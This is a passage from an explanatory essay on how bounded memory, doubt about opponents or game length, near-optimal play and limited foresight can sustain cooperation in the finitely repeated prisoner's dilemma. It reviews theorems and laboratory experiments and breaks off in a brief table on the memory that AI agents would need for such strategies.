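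As in Neyman's theorem, the equilibrium depends on the players' limits. A deviator with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and predict the punishment, much as a player with enough states could count the rounds. Halpern and colleagues also give a version in which players are willing to carry out their threats. It uses shorter punishments and changes the keys often, because for any public key there is some program that happens to contain the right private key.

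Both papers concern endless games. For two players in a prisoner's dilemma, finding a punishment was never the difficulty, since they can simply defect.

### One wrong move

Yishay Mor and Jeffrey Rosenschein also object in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that codes like the business cards will collapse under noise. In the 1,000-round example, if each move has a one in 100 chance of going wrong, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Even if the chance is one in 10,000, the probability of a breakdown before the end is about 18%.

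Making the machines more forgiving is difficult. If Column's machine forgave one wrong move, Row would deliberately defect once during cooperation and gain a point without counting anything. Grim is unforgiving too, so a limit below T doesn't remove the problem. But players with machines that small can use tit-for-tat, which at least doesn't answer a single error with permanent defection.

Mor and Rosenschein propose a different limit, on how fast players can compute. Their game lasts for a fixed number N of clock ticks. In each tick a player can cooperate, defect or, if she is still computing, wait. If either player waits, neither earns anything in that tick. A player can check whether her opponent cooperated without waiting, because she only has to compare a single bit. To check whether the end has come, she has to compare a counter with N, and Mor and Rosenschein assume that she can't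 compare that many bits in one tick. For N = 100 the counter has seven bits, so a player who can compare at most six per tick must wait.

Both players use a version of grim that treats waiting as a defection. With the payoffs used here, they earn 3N points each. A player who stops once to check the counter loses 3 points for that tick, and her opponent then defects. Her total is at most 3(N − 2) + 1, or 295 points instead of 300 when N = 100. Neither player has to fill the other's memory, because checking the counter loses more points than the last defection gains.

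Mor and Rosenschein state that the players must not know N when they design their strategies, since otherwise they could prepare a list of moves in advance. They say that their model doesn't yet deal with design complexity. Their version of grim also doesn't handle noise, since one accidental delay ends cooperation. They suggest letting players leave a partner and find a new one, so that an error ends only that relationship and the players can still cooperate with others for the rest of the game.

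### From constant defection to cooperation

Constant defection is an equilibrium under every limit discussed here, so players also need a way to get from there to a cooperative equilibrium. They could design a code together before play, but a code can also spread from a small group. Suppose a large population plays the 1,000-round game in random pairs, and most players always defect. A player who uses the business cards loses about 3.5 points against a defector, because she cooperates in a few early rounds before her machine detects the first wrong move. Against another player with the same cards, she earns 2,836 points instead of about 1,000. Using the cards is therefore better than always defecting once roughly one player in 500 uses them. This doesn't explain how even a few players come to share such an elaborate code, but grim can spread in the same way and is much easier to find.

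### Does selection favour cooperation?

Players who copy whatever has worked for others don't need to compute a best reply. Axelrod's simulations are the best-known evidence that cooperation spreads this way. But Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes their outcome to their restricted set of strategies, which produced a game with many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finitely repeated game, defectors eventually exploited and eliminated cooperation, but the populations could seem to settle long before that, with partial cooperation lasting for extended periods.

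A simple calculation suggests why the decline can take so long. Suppose that 99% of players play grim for 100 rounds and 1% play a variant that also defects in the last round, and that strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. The variant earns one point more than grim against either type, an advantage of about a third of 1%, so it needs about 2,700 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. Defecting from round 99 becomes advantageous only as the variant becomes common, and the same pattern repeats for each earlier round, back to the first. A limit of 99 states would prevent this process from starting.

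In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs* (1996), Teck-Hua Ho used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to evolve automata that play the finitely repeated game. The first generation defected often, but the population came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho lowered a machine's payoff according to its size, but survived when he lowered it for switching between states.

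The difference fits the theory. A charge on size gives a cooperating machine a reason to drop its unused punishment state, as in Rubinstein's cost model. A charge on switching doesn't, because two grim machines that cooperate never leave their first state. It does discourage counting, because a machine that counts to 100 switches 99 times and, even at 0.02 points per switch, would lose 1.98 points to gain one. A simulation can't establish that cooperation would last for ever, though, and Nachbar's populations also looked stable for long periods.

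Theorists disagree about what selection favours in the infinitely repeated game when larger machines carry a tiny penalty. Binmore and Samuelson (1992) argued in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* that it favours cooperation. Oscar Volij replied in *In Defense of DEFECT* (2002) that the only evolutionarily stable machine is the one-state machine that always defects.

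Binmore and Samuelson's disagreement with Volij depends on whether the penalty for an extra state is smaller than the gain from meeting other newcomers. Suppose that a share q of grim players enters a population of constant defectors. Against a defector, grim loses a point once, which doesn't affect its long-run average of 1. Against another grim player it averages 3. Its overall average is therefore 1 + 2q, compared with 1 for constant defection, but it has one more state. Grim spreads if the penalty for that state is less than 2q, and constant defection survives if the penalty is more. Binmore and Samuelson compare the strategies' sizes only if the two also do equally well against the newcomers, which amounts to assuming that the penalty is smaller than 2q. Volij compares sizes as soon as the strategies earn the same against the existing population, and so favours constant defection.

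Even if cooperation becomes established, the threats that sustain it may become rarer by chance. Suppose a population consists mostly of Showoff machines, which defect once and then cooperate with each other, but a few machines defect once and then cooperate whatever happens. These few also have two states and average 3, so selection doesn't remove them. If their share drifts above one third, a constant defector averages more than 3, because it gets 4 from them and 2.5 from the Showoffs.

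## Which other small departures from the standard assumptions stop the unraveling?

A cap on memory stops the unraveling by preventing players from carrying out a plan to defect in the last round. Players who can count the rounds may still cooperate if they have slight doubts about each other or about the length of the game, don't mind losing a fraction of a point, or don't look far ahead.

### A small doubt about the opponent

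David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson wrote *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* to explain why people in experiments cooperate for much of a game with a known end. They assume that Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat, and that otherwise she is rational. They look for sequential equilibria, in which each player does what is best at every point given his or her beliefs, and revises those beliefs by the rules of probability.

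A rational Row has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because as soon as she makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both players know that she is rational and defect to the end. To work out how long she will imitate it, we count only the points above the 1 per round that mutual defection brings, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 per round, defecting alone 3, and cooperating alone −1.

1. With n rounds left, Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If she is a tit-for-tat player, he gains 2n points. If she isn't, he loses at most 1. On average he can therefore expect at least 2qn − 1.
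2. If Column has just defected, Row will defect in the next round, so he needs one round to make peace, which costs him a point. He can still expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
3. A rational Row can play tit-for-tat herself, and Column's minimum still holds if she does. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 4 points behind her opponent, so Row can expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 6.
4. Suppose Column has just cooperated. If Row defects, she gains at most 3 points now and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she loses at most 1 point now and can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 6 afterwards.

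Cooperating is better for Row if 2q(n − 2) − 7 > 3, or n > 2 + 5/q. While she imitates tit-for-tat, Column learns nothing about her, so q stays the same. She therefore plays tit-for-tat for certain until 52 rounds are left if q is 10%, or until 502 are left if q is 1%.

Until then, Column can be certain that Row will play tit-for-tat, and each defection leaves him 2 points worse off than steady cooperation would. He would accept that loss only for what he can earn later, and he can earn at most 105 points in the last 52 rounds. He therefore defects at most 52 times before those rounds begin, and Row answers each defection with one of her own. Including the last 52 rounds, somebody defects in at most about 160 rounds. This number depends on q but not on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds it is less than 2% of the total.

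The bounds are loose. In one of the paper's examples, Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the bound allows defection in the last ten. The argument also gives no guarantee when the game is too short. In a game of 100 rounds, it guarantees that Row starts with tit-for-tat only if the doubt is more than about 5%.

Column's doubt makes cooperation a stronger prediction than a cap on states does. Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium under every cap, but it is not a sequential equilibrium when Column has this doubt and the game has enough rounds.

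Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is rational, as long as Row isn't sure he knows it. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he earns more that way. The same happens if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that she does. Kreps and colleagues show that this chain of uncertainty can continue for any number of steps. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as the players lack common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player.

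Whether doubt sustains cooperation depends on what the players are unsure about, however. If Column thought that Row might be someone who always cooperates, he would have no reason to treat her well, and she would have no reason to imitate such a person. Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about payoffs, where a player might enjoy cooperating with a cooperator. Both players defect throughout if only one of them has this doubt about the other. If both have it, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, provided each expects the other to cooperate, but constant defection remains possible.

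Doubt about the other player's memory can have a similar effect in games with less conflict. Aumann and Sorin studied games in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. If each player thinks the other might be following a fixed strategy with bounded recall, the game has equilibria in which neither player randomises, and all of them give payoffs close to those of the best outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because a player who defects alone earns more than under mutual cooperation.

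### A small doubt about the number of rounds

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, left the players fully rational and weakened only their shared knowledge of the number of rounds, T. His departure from common knowledge is small in three respects:

- The players always know T to within some number K of rounds.
- With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual of order εT. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, "everyone knows that everyone knows" holds for ten layers.
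- The deviation of T from its expected value is exponentially small.

In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, the players know T to within one round, and the result is about Nash equilibria. In the published theorem, subgame-perfect equilibria can come close to any feasible, individually rational outcome of any game.

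A coin-tossing example, much simpler than the general theorem, shows why so little uncertainty is enough. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and j is the number of tails before that. The game lasts 1,000 rounds if j is below 20, and 981 + j rounds otherwise. The players learn only which range j falls in. Row's ranges are 0, 1–2, 3–4 and so on, and Column's are 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on.

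The game lasts 1,000 rounds in all but about one case in a million, and the players always know its length to within one round. With probability above 99.9%, both players know that it lasts 1,000 rounds, both know that both know this, and so on for at least ten layers. But it is never common knowledge that the game lasts 1,000 rounds. If j is 0, Column thinks that j may be 1, in which case Row would think that j may be 2, and so on up to a player who thinks that the game may last 1,001 rounds.

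Both players can now cooperate for at least 979 rounds. Each takes the higher number in the range he or she was given, adds 980, and starts to defect in that round, or earlier if the other player has defected. Suppose Column learns that j is 4 or 5, so that he is due to start in round 985. If j is 4, Row starts in round 984. If j is 5, she starts in round 986. He could start in round 984 too, with these results:

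| Value of j | Probability for Column | Change if he starts one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/3 | +1 (he gets 1 instead of 0 in round 984) |
| 5 | 1/3 | −2 (he gets 4 + 1 instead of 3 + 4 in rounds 984 and 985) |

On average he gains nothing. Starting even earlier doesn't help him either, and waiting longer loses him a point if j is 5. The same is true for every range either player might be given, so the plans are an equilibrium. If the coin is slightly more likely to land tails, starting earlier makes a player strictly worse off.

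Each player compares only two neighbouring values of j, and the higher one has to be about half as likely as the lower. It takes twenty such steps to reach a game longer than 1,000 rounds, so the chance of such a game can be tiny. In general, with each extra layer of mutual knowledge, the players lose about one round of cooperation at the end, and the required uncertainty shrinks by a constant factor. With εT layers, they lose cooperation in about a fraction ε of the game, and the required uncertainty is exponentially small in εT. The example works only if games of every length are possible, however unlikely, because a commonly known upper limit would bring back the unraveling.

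Other kinds of private information about the end have much the same effect. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player's signal gives the true number of rounds and the other's gives five fewer. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows it, but cooperation until the second-last round can be a subgame-perfect outcome, as can constant defection. In Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), each player has a private deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when the two deadlines are so strongly correlated that the players are arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the end, as two partners may be before they dissolve their business.

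### When missing common knowledge destroys coordination

In other games, the same kind of doubt makes the players worse off. Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his electronic mail game. In a version with simple numbers, Row and Column each choose A or B. A is the right choice on some days and B on others, and each player earns 2 points if both choose correctly. A player who chooses B loses 4 points if the other chooses A, or if A is right that day. In every other case a player gets 0. If it were common knowledge that B was right, both could safely choose it.

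Only Row can see which kind of day it is. On a B day, her computer sends Column's computer a message, his sends a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives an A day a probability of 0.51 and a B day 0.49.

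1. On an A day, Row's computer sends nothing and she chooses A, because B would lose her 4 points.
2. Suppose Column's computer has sent nothing. Either it is an A day, which has probability 0.51, or the message on a B day got lost, which has probability 0.49ε. An A day is much more likely, so he chooses A.
3. Suppose Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost or his confirmation did. The first has probability ε and the second (1 − ε)ε, since her message must have arrived before he could confirm it. So it is more likely than not that Column has received nothing and will choose A. By choosing B, she would gain 2 points with a probability below one half and lose 4 with a probability above one half. She chooses A.
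4. Column reasons in the same way if his computer has sent one message and received no reply, then Row does if hers has sent two, and so on without end.

Both players therefore choose A after any number of messages. After a hundred confirmations, each knows that B is right, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many layers, but they still earn 0 instead of 2. More reliable messages don't help unless they never fail. *Faulty Communication* found that the result in *Electronic mail* also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may hold even if the players decide for themselves whether to communicate.

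In the mail game, the induction starts from A days, when Row chooses A whatever Column does, and the players' doubts extend that caution to other days. Common knowledge that B is right would prevent the induction from starting there. In the prisoner's dilemma, the induction starts from a last round that both players can identify, and defection spreads back to earlier rounds. The coin-tossing example has no such last round because there is no longest possible game. Whether a lack of common knowledge helps the players therefore depends on which choice is safe where the induction starts.

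### Players who accept almost the best payoff

In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Radner (1980) changed the players' aims instead of their knowledge. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The players may know of a better strategy, but they don't bother to switch for so small a gain.

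In a game of 100 rounds, the best reply to grim gains only one point, by defecting in the last round. That averages 0.01 per round, or a third of 1% of the payoff, so two players who ignore gains that small can cooperate to the end. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they need to ignore only 0.001 per round. However small the tolerance per round, cooperation is an ε-equilibrium if the game is long enough.

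But the players could also stop cooperating much earlier. If both plan to cooperate for 40 rounds and then defect, the best reply is to start defecting in round 40, which again gains one point, so this plan is just as good an ε-equilibrium as full cooperation. Radner found the same in his model, in which a few firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. A cartel can last for any given time if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, but all the equilibria are close to ordinary competition when there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime.

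The result depends on when a player measures the gain. One point in 300 looks negligible at the start of the game, but in round 100 the choice is between 4 points and 3. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, propose a stricter notion of equilibrium, in which a player's choice must be within ε of the best one at the moment when she could deviate. If the players use fixed strategies and ignore only gains of less than one point, the whole unraveling returns, because each step gains a full point. Radner's players have to keep ignoring a gain that grows relative to what is left as the end approaches.

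### Players who look only a few rounds ahead

People who play chess or plan a project usually think a few steps ahead and have only a vague idea of what comes later. Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, models this by assuming that each player forecasts only the next few rounds. The player's expectations about later rounds depend on a state of mind that varies at random. In equilibrium, the short forecasts must be correct after every history of play. Jehiel found that limited foresight can sometimes induce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

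His model concerns discounted repeated games and doesn't directly apply to games in which the players know the last round. Suppose that players in a 100-round game look five rounds ahead and assume that cooperation will continue beyond that. In round 94 they see only as far as round 99, so they cooperate. In round 95 they can see round 100, reason back from it, and defect in all six remaining rounds. They cooperate for 94 rounds, but in round 94 they wrongly expect to cooperate in round 95.

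If the players had to forecast even one round ahead correctly, as Jehiel requires, they would know in round 94 that both would defect in round 95 whatever happened. Unless their present move affected what they expected from later rounds, they would defect in round 94 too, and the unraveling would continue back to round 1. Short sight protects cooperation in a game with a known end only if players also misjudge the rounds they can foresee, or if their vague ideas about the future give them another reason to cooperate.

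Heller (2015), in *Three Steps Ahead*, asks why players with longer foresight wouldn't displace those with shorter foresight. In his model the length of the game is uncertain, and a player's foresight determines how long before the end she learns it. Each player also has some chance of seeing her opponent's foresight. If that chance is not too close to zero or one, a population in which some players look one step ahead and others three can be evolutionarily stable. It is the only stable population that cooperates efficiently early in the game. Longer foresight lets a player defect sooner, but it is a disadvantage when opponents notice it and stop cooperating with her.

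### Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

All these explanations assume that without some departure, rational players would defect from the start. Critics of *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* doubt this for games in which players move in turn, because the paper's theorem relies on what players would do at points in the game they never reach.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, replied with a proof that avoids such points. In the centipede game, Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. In a version with four moves, the payoffs are as follows.

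| The game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Suppose Ann and Bob have common knowledge that both will choose rationally at every move they actually reach, and that the latest move they could then reach is, say, move 3. At move 2, Bob knows that if he lets the game go on, Ann will stop at move 3 and he will get 3 points. He could get 4 by stopping at once, so a rational Bob would not let the game reach move 3. The same argument rules out every move except the first, so Ann stops immediately, and she gets 2 points and Bob gets 1.

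Aumann assumes nothing here about rationality at moves that nobody reaches, but this shortcut doesn't work for every game of this kind. In general, his theorem needs the stronger assumption that players would also be rational at unreached moves, which Binmore questions. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists other objections, including the view that common knowledge of rationality is inconsistent in games with several moves.

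Capretta checked Aumann's theorem in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* using Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. An error in the reasoning is therefore unlikely, so the dispute is about whether the assumptions describe rational people. One important assumption is that the players *know* the others are rational, which means they can't be wrong about it. Ben-Porath showed in 1997 that if they are certain of it but could be mistaken, outcomes other than the backward-induction one are possible.

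The doubt about tit-for-tat players avoids this problem. When Row cooperates, Column can explain it by the possibility that she is playing tit-for-tat, and he can use the rules of probability to revise his beliefs. If he had been certain that she would defect, he could not have used those rules to work out what to believe after she cooperated. Even a very small initial doubt therefore makes a large difference to how he interprets fifty rounds of cooperation.

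### How to tell the explanations apart

A player's first defection is informative because the explanations place it at different points.

| Explanation | When players start to defect | Effect of a longer game | Effect of more memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on states, with grim | never if neither can count to the end; in the last round if only one can | makes counting harder | ends cooperation once both can count |
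| Doubt about the opponent | in a final stretch that depends on the doubt | the stretch keeps a limited length | none |
| Doubt about the horizon | near the end, earlier with more layers of mutual knowledge | depends on how many layers are added | none |
| Near-optimal play | in any round, or never | a smaller tolerance per round is enough | none |
| Short foresight, with wrong forecasts | when the end comes into view | the stretch keeps the same length | none, unless it improves foresight |

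Of the five departures, only the cap on states stops the unraveling by limiting memory. Halpern and Pass proposed an experiment with a visible round counter that would test this, because the counter should lead players to defect near the end only if they had been unable to keep count. The prediction is less clear for players who use codes such as the business cards, because those codes work for machines that could count if they had nothing else to remember.

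Changing what the players know about each other can distinguish doubt about the opponent from short foresight. If a trusted third party announces publicly that neither player is committed to tit-for-tat, players who cooperate because of that doubt should defect from the start, while short-sighted players should still cooperate until they can see the end. Lengthening the game from 100 rounds to 1,000 won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a final stretch of defection that doesn't grow with the game. A public announcement of the exact number of rounds should likewise end cooperation that depends on doubt about the game's length, but a private message to each player should not, because it leaves each unsure what the other has heard.

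Near-optimal play is harder to refute because it allows defection to start at any time, but it does predict how payoffs affect cooperation. Suppose that defecting in the last round of a 100-round game gains 50 points instead of one, and everything else stays the same. A player who cooperates to the end then gives up an average of 0.5 points per round instead of 0.01, so fewer players should do so.

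## Do people behave as if complexity held them back?

When people play a short repeated prisoner's dilemma many times with changing partners, most of them learn to cooperate early in each game and defect near the end. With more practice, they start to defect earlier. Cooperation unravels in the direction that backward induction predicts, but people seem to learn each step from experience.

### Learning to defect first

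In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 economics and business students played 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and kept written records. They believed they would never meet the same opponent twice, but each actually played within a group of six. In every round they chose a high or a low price. If both players chose high, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose low, each earned 10. If the prices differed, the player with the low price earned 145 and the other lost 50.

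In the third game, only 4 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then defected to the end once someone had defected. In the 13th game 16 pairs did so, and in the 23rd all 18 did.

By then the students had begun planning to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker inferred the students' plans from their choices, expectations and written reasons. The average planned round of defection fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, counting a plan never to defect first as round 11. Three students refused on principle to defect first.

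A simple learning rule describes most of these changes. If Row's opponent defects before Row planned to, Row moves her planned defection one round earlier with probability α. If both defect in the same round, she moves it one round earlier with probability β. If she defects first, she moves it one round later with probability γ, because she might have gained by waiting. Students' plans moved in a direction the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. A player can follow this rule without reasoning back from the last round.

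Whether cooperation survives under this rule can depend on tiny differences. Selten and Stoecker calculated what would happen in a very large population where nobody initially plans to defect. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, almost everyone eventually defects in one of the last three rounds if α is 0.264, and in one of the first three if α is 0.265. In a small group, the rule always leads to constant defection eventually, but this may take a very long time. Selten and Stoecker warned that some cooperation might survive under slightly different assumptions, and 25 games were too few to find out.

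### Why experience seemed to have opposite effects

Other experiments appeared to contradict this one. When James Andreoni and John Miller had people play ten-round games in 1993, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel re-analysed the data from this and four other experiments, which had 340 subjects in all, and ran a new experiment.

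In experiments, beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most people settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then defecting to the end. In the five earlier experiments, the share of play that fits such a strategy rose from 52% in the first game to 79% in the last. As stray early defections disappear, the average first defection comes later, even if people are choosing earlier thresholds.

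In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. They knew that every game in their session would last four rounds or, in other sessions, eight. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 units and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the difficult version, they earned 87 and 5 respectively.

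| Version | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

In the easy eight-round version, the average first defection came in round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment. But among pairs in which neither player defected in the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

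Further unraveling might take far longer than any laboratory session. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation can stay above 80% long after the real sessions ended, although it was still slowly declining after 1,000 games. In the other three versions, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10%.

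The payoffs explain most of this difference. When the simulated subjects from the easy eight-round version played with the difficult payoffs, cooperation took fewer than 50 games to fall below 10%.

### Is a longer induction harder?

People cooperate more in longer games, and many researchers have assumed that this is because players find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. But longer games also make cooperation more valuable. If Row plays grim against a constant defector, she loses only in the first round, however long the game is, while the benefit of cooperating with another grim player grows with the length of the game.

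Embrey and colleagues captured this trade-off in one number: how likely Row must think it that her partner plays grim, and not constant defection, before grim earns her as much as defecting throughout. In the easy four-round game her payoffs are:

| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim** | 204 | 139 |
| **Row always defects** | 180 | 156 |

Playing grim gains her 24 units if her partner also plays grim and loses her 17 if her partner always defects, so she needs to believe the probability that her partner plays grim is at least 17/41, or 41%. In the difficult eight-round game, the gain is 48 and the loss 34, which gives 41% again. The required probability is 19% in the easy eight-round game, where people cooperated most, and 100% in the difficult four-round game, where they cooperated least.

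Embrey and colleagues could use the two games with the same figure to test the effect of the induction's length alone. If people cooperate because long inductions are hard, they should cooperate more in the eight-round game than in the four-round one. A limit on states would have the same effect, because the rounds of a longer game are harder to count. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games, but the averages in games 16–30 were 57% and 45%, so a modest effect remains possible.

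### What people pay to avoid complicated rules

Reasoning back from the last round is only one way a strategy can be demanding. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) measured how much people dislike following a rule, whether or not they could have worked it out themselves. He asked 275 people, mostly undergraduates, to carry out 14 rules he had designed as automata. They typed 20 letters for each rule, and after each letter the computer showed a random letter that could change what they had to type next. One rule told them to type one letter until they saw a particular signal and then to type another forever. This is the grim trigger strategy, with letters in place of moves.

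Afterwards, Oprea offered subjects a choice between repeating such a rule and typing the same letter over and over for $2. Subjects named the lowest payment for which they would take the harder rule. The computer then drew a payment between $2 and $6, and subjects got the harder rule, at that payment, only if the payment was at least as high as the amount they had named, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The cost of the rule is the amount they named minus $2.

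| Rule | Average cost | Average time | Attempts with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| Defect after three defections, start over after a cooperation | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
| A four-state rule with nothing to count | $1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat, described with four states | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

Each extra state added about $0.24 to the cost, and each extra transition about $0.12. A new state always needs at least one transition, so Oprea counted only transitions beyond one per state. Extra states also made people slower and more prone to mistakes, but extra transitions did neither. People thus dislike both the states that are costly in Rubinstein's model and the monitoring that Banks and Sundaram added.

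Grim and tit-for-tat have two states each, but people found grim much easier. Once a grim player starts to defect, she can stop watching her opponent, whereas a tit-for-tat player must keep watching to the end. In rules that, like grim, have a final state the player never leaves, each extra state added only about 10 cents.

The results for counting are stronger evidence against the idea that a limit on states explains human cooperation. The rule that waits for three defections has as many states and transitions as the four-state rule below it in the table, but it cost people 50 cents less. Removing two states from a rule would save about as much, so people probably kept a running count in their heads. A person can count to a hundred without learning a separate instruction for each number, which Neyman's machines cannot do.

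People also failed to simplify rules as the theory assumes. Neyman counts two states in tit-for-tat however it is described, but in Oprea's experiment the longer description of the same behaviour cost people 79 cents more than the shorter one.

Rules became easier to follow with practice. After repeating a rule ten times, people took about a third less time to follow it. Those who had made almost no mistakes at the start now wanted 48 cents less to do it again, a drop equivalent to removing about two states from the rule. About half of that drop disappeared when Oprea changed only the letters. People who had to work out a rule's final response in their heads wanted about 30 cents more than those who carried it out step by step, so planning a strategy may be more of a burden than playing one.

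These costs can affect what people choose as well as what they say they would pay. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) gave people bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. Most people used rules with few states, even when a more complicated rule would have earned more. When the computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best rule.

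### Do more capable players cooperate less?

In repeated dilemmas without a known end, researchers have found that people with greater ability defect less. If people cooperated because they couldn't manage a more profitable strategy, those with greater ability should defect more.

In *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, Jones (2014) made cooperative strategies more complicated by making either the cooperative or the uncooperative action depend on the state of the game. People then cooperated less and more often chose a simpler, selfish strategy. This happened even when only the uncooperative action was harder to keep track of, because players need that action to punish defection. People with higher standardised test scores were more likely to cooperate.

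Groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos compared groups of people with similar IQ scores with mixed groups, and attributed much of how players interacted to differences in attention and working memory. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against a robot that used the grim strategy. Cognitive differences predicted who played well and who made errors, while other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation.

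In these games, conditional cooperation is more complex than constant defection. The evidence therefore fits models that penalize complexity, in which players may give up the threat of punishment to keep their strategies simple. It doesn't test Neyman's theorem, because players gain nothing by counting rounds when they don't know which is the last. A more capable player might cooperate more in a game without a known end but defect sooner in a game with one.

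### Which explanation fits best?

A limit on states explains little of what people do in games of four to ten rounds. Players could consult records of earlier rounds, and most players with experience defected in the last one. If memory had been the obstacle, they would have kept cooperating to the end. They also generally kept the threat of punishment, which Rubinstein's cost model suggests they would drop. Embrey and colleagues saw no sign that anyone cooperated regardless of what the other player did. Partners usually defect near the end of these games, so the punishment state seldom goes unused and players have a reason to keep it.

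A combination of learning and near-optimal play fits people's behavior best. Embrey and colleagues estimated what each strategy would have earned against the other subjects in the easy eight-round version. At first the best plan was to start defecting in round 7 or 8, and by the end of the session it was round 5 or 6. Many people waited too long to defect, but they lost little by waiting and so had only a weak reason to change. In the difficult eight-round version, constant defection was the best strategy throughout the session, and by the last game it was also the most common. Radner's near-optimal players would also respond to the size of the gain, although his model doesn't describe how they learn.

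Doubt about the opponent is probably also part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Selten and Stoecker objected that the model of Kreps and colleagues predicts cooperation followed by defection even among beginners, who in fact have to learn both. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, cooperation unraveled only slightly faster. Short foresight could also produce defection in the final rounds, but players would have to see further ahead as they gained experience. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people what they expected the other player to do in games with and without a known end. The answers were generally accurate, and people expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game, so they were not simply overlooking the last round.

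None of these experiments shows what people would do in a game too long for them to keep count. Halpern and Pass proposed an experiment with a round counter, which could show this if the game lasted hundreds of rounds and the players kept no written records.

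## Are AI agents limited in the way the theorems require?

A computer program won't lose count in a game of several hundred rounds, as a person might. Neyman measures memory in states. A program with B bits of working memory can be in 2<sup>B</sup> states, because each extra bit doubles the number.

| What a machine has to do | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Play grim | 2 | 1 |
| Count to 100 | 100 | 7 |
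| Use the business cards in the 1,000-round example | up to 4,000 | 12 |
| Use T<sup>3</sup> states in a game of 1,000 rounds | 1 billion | 30 |
| Remember every move of an opponent over 100 rounds | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 100 |

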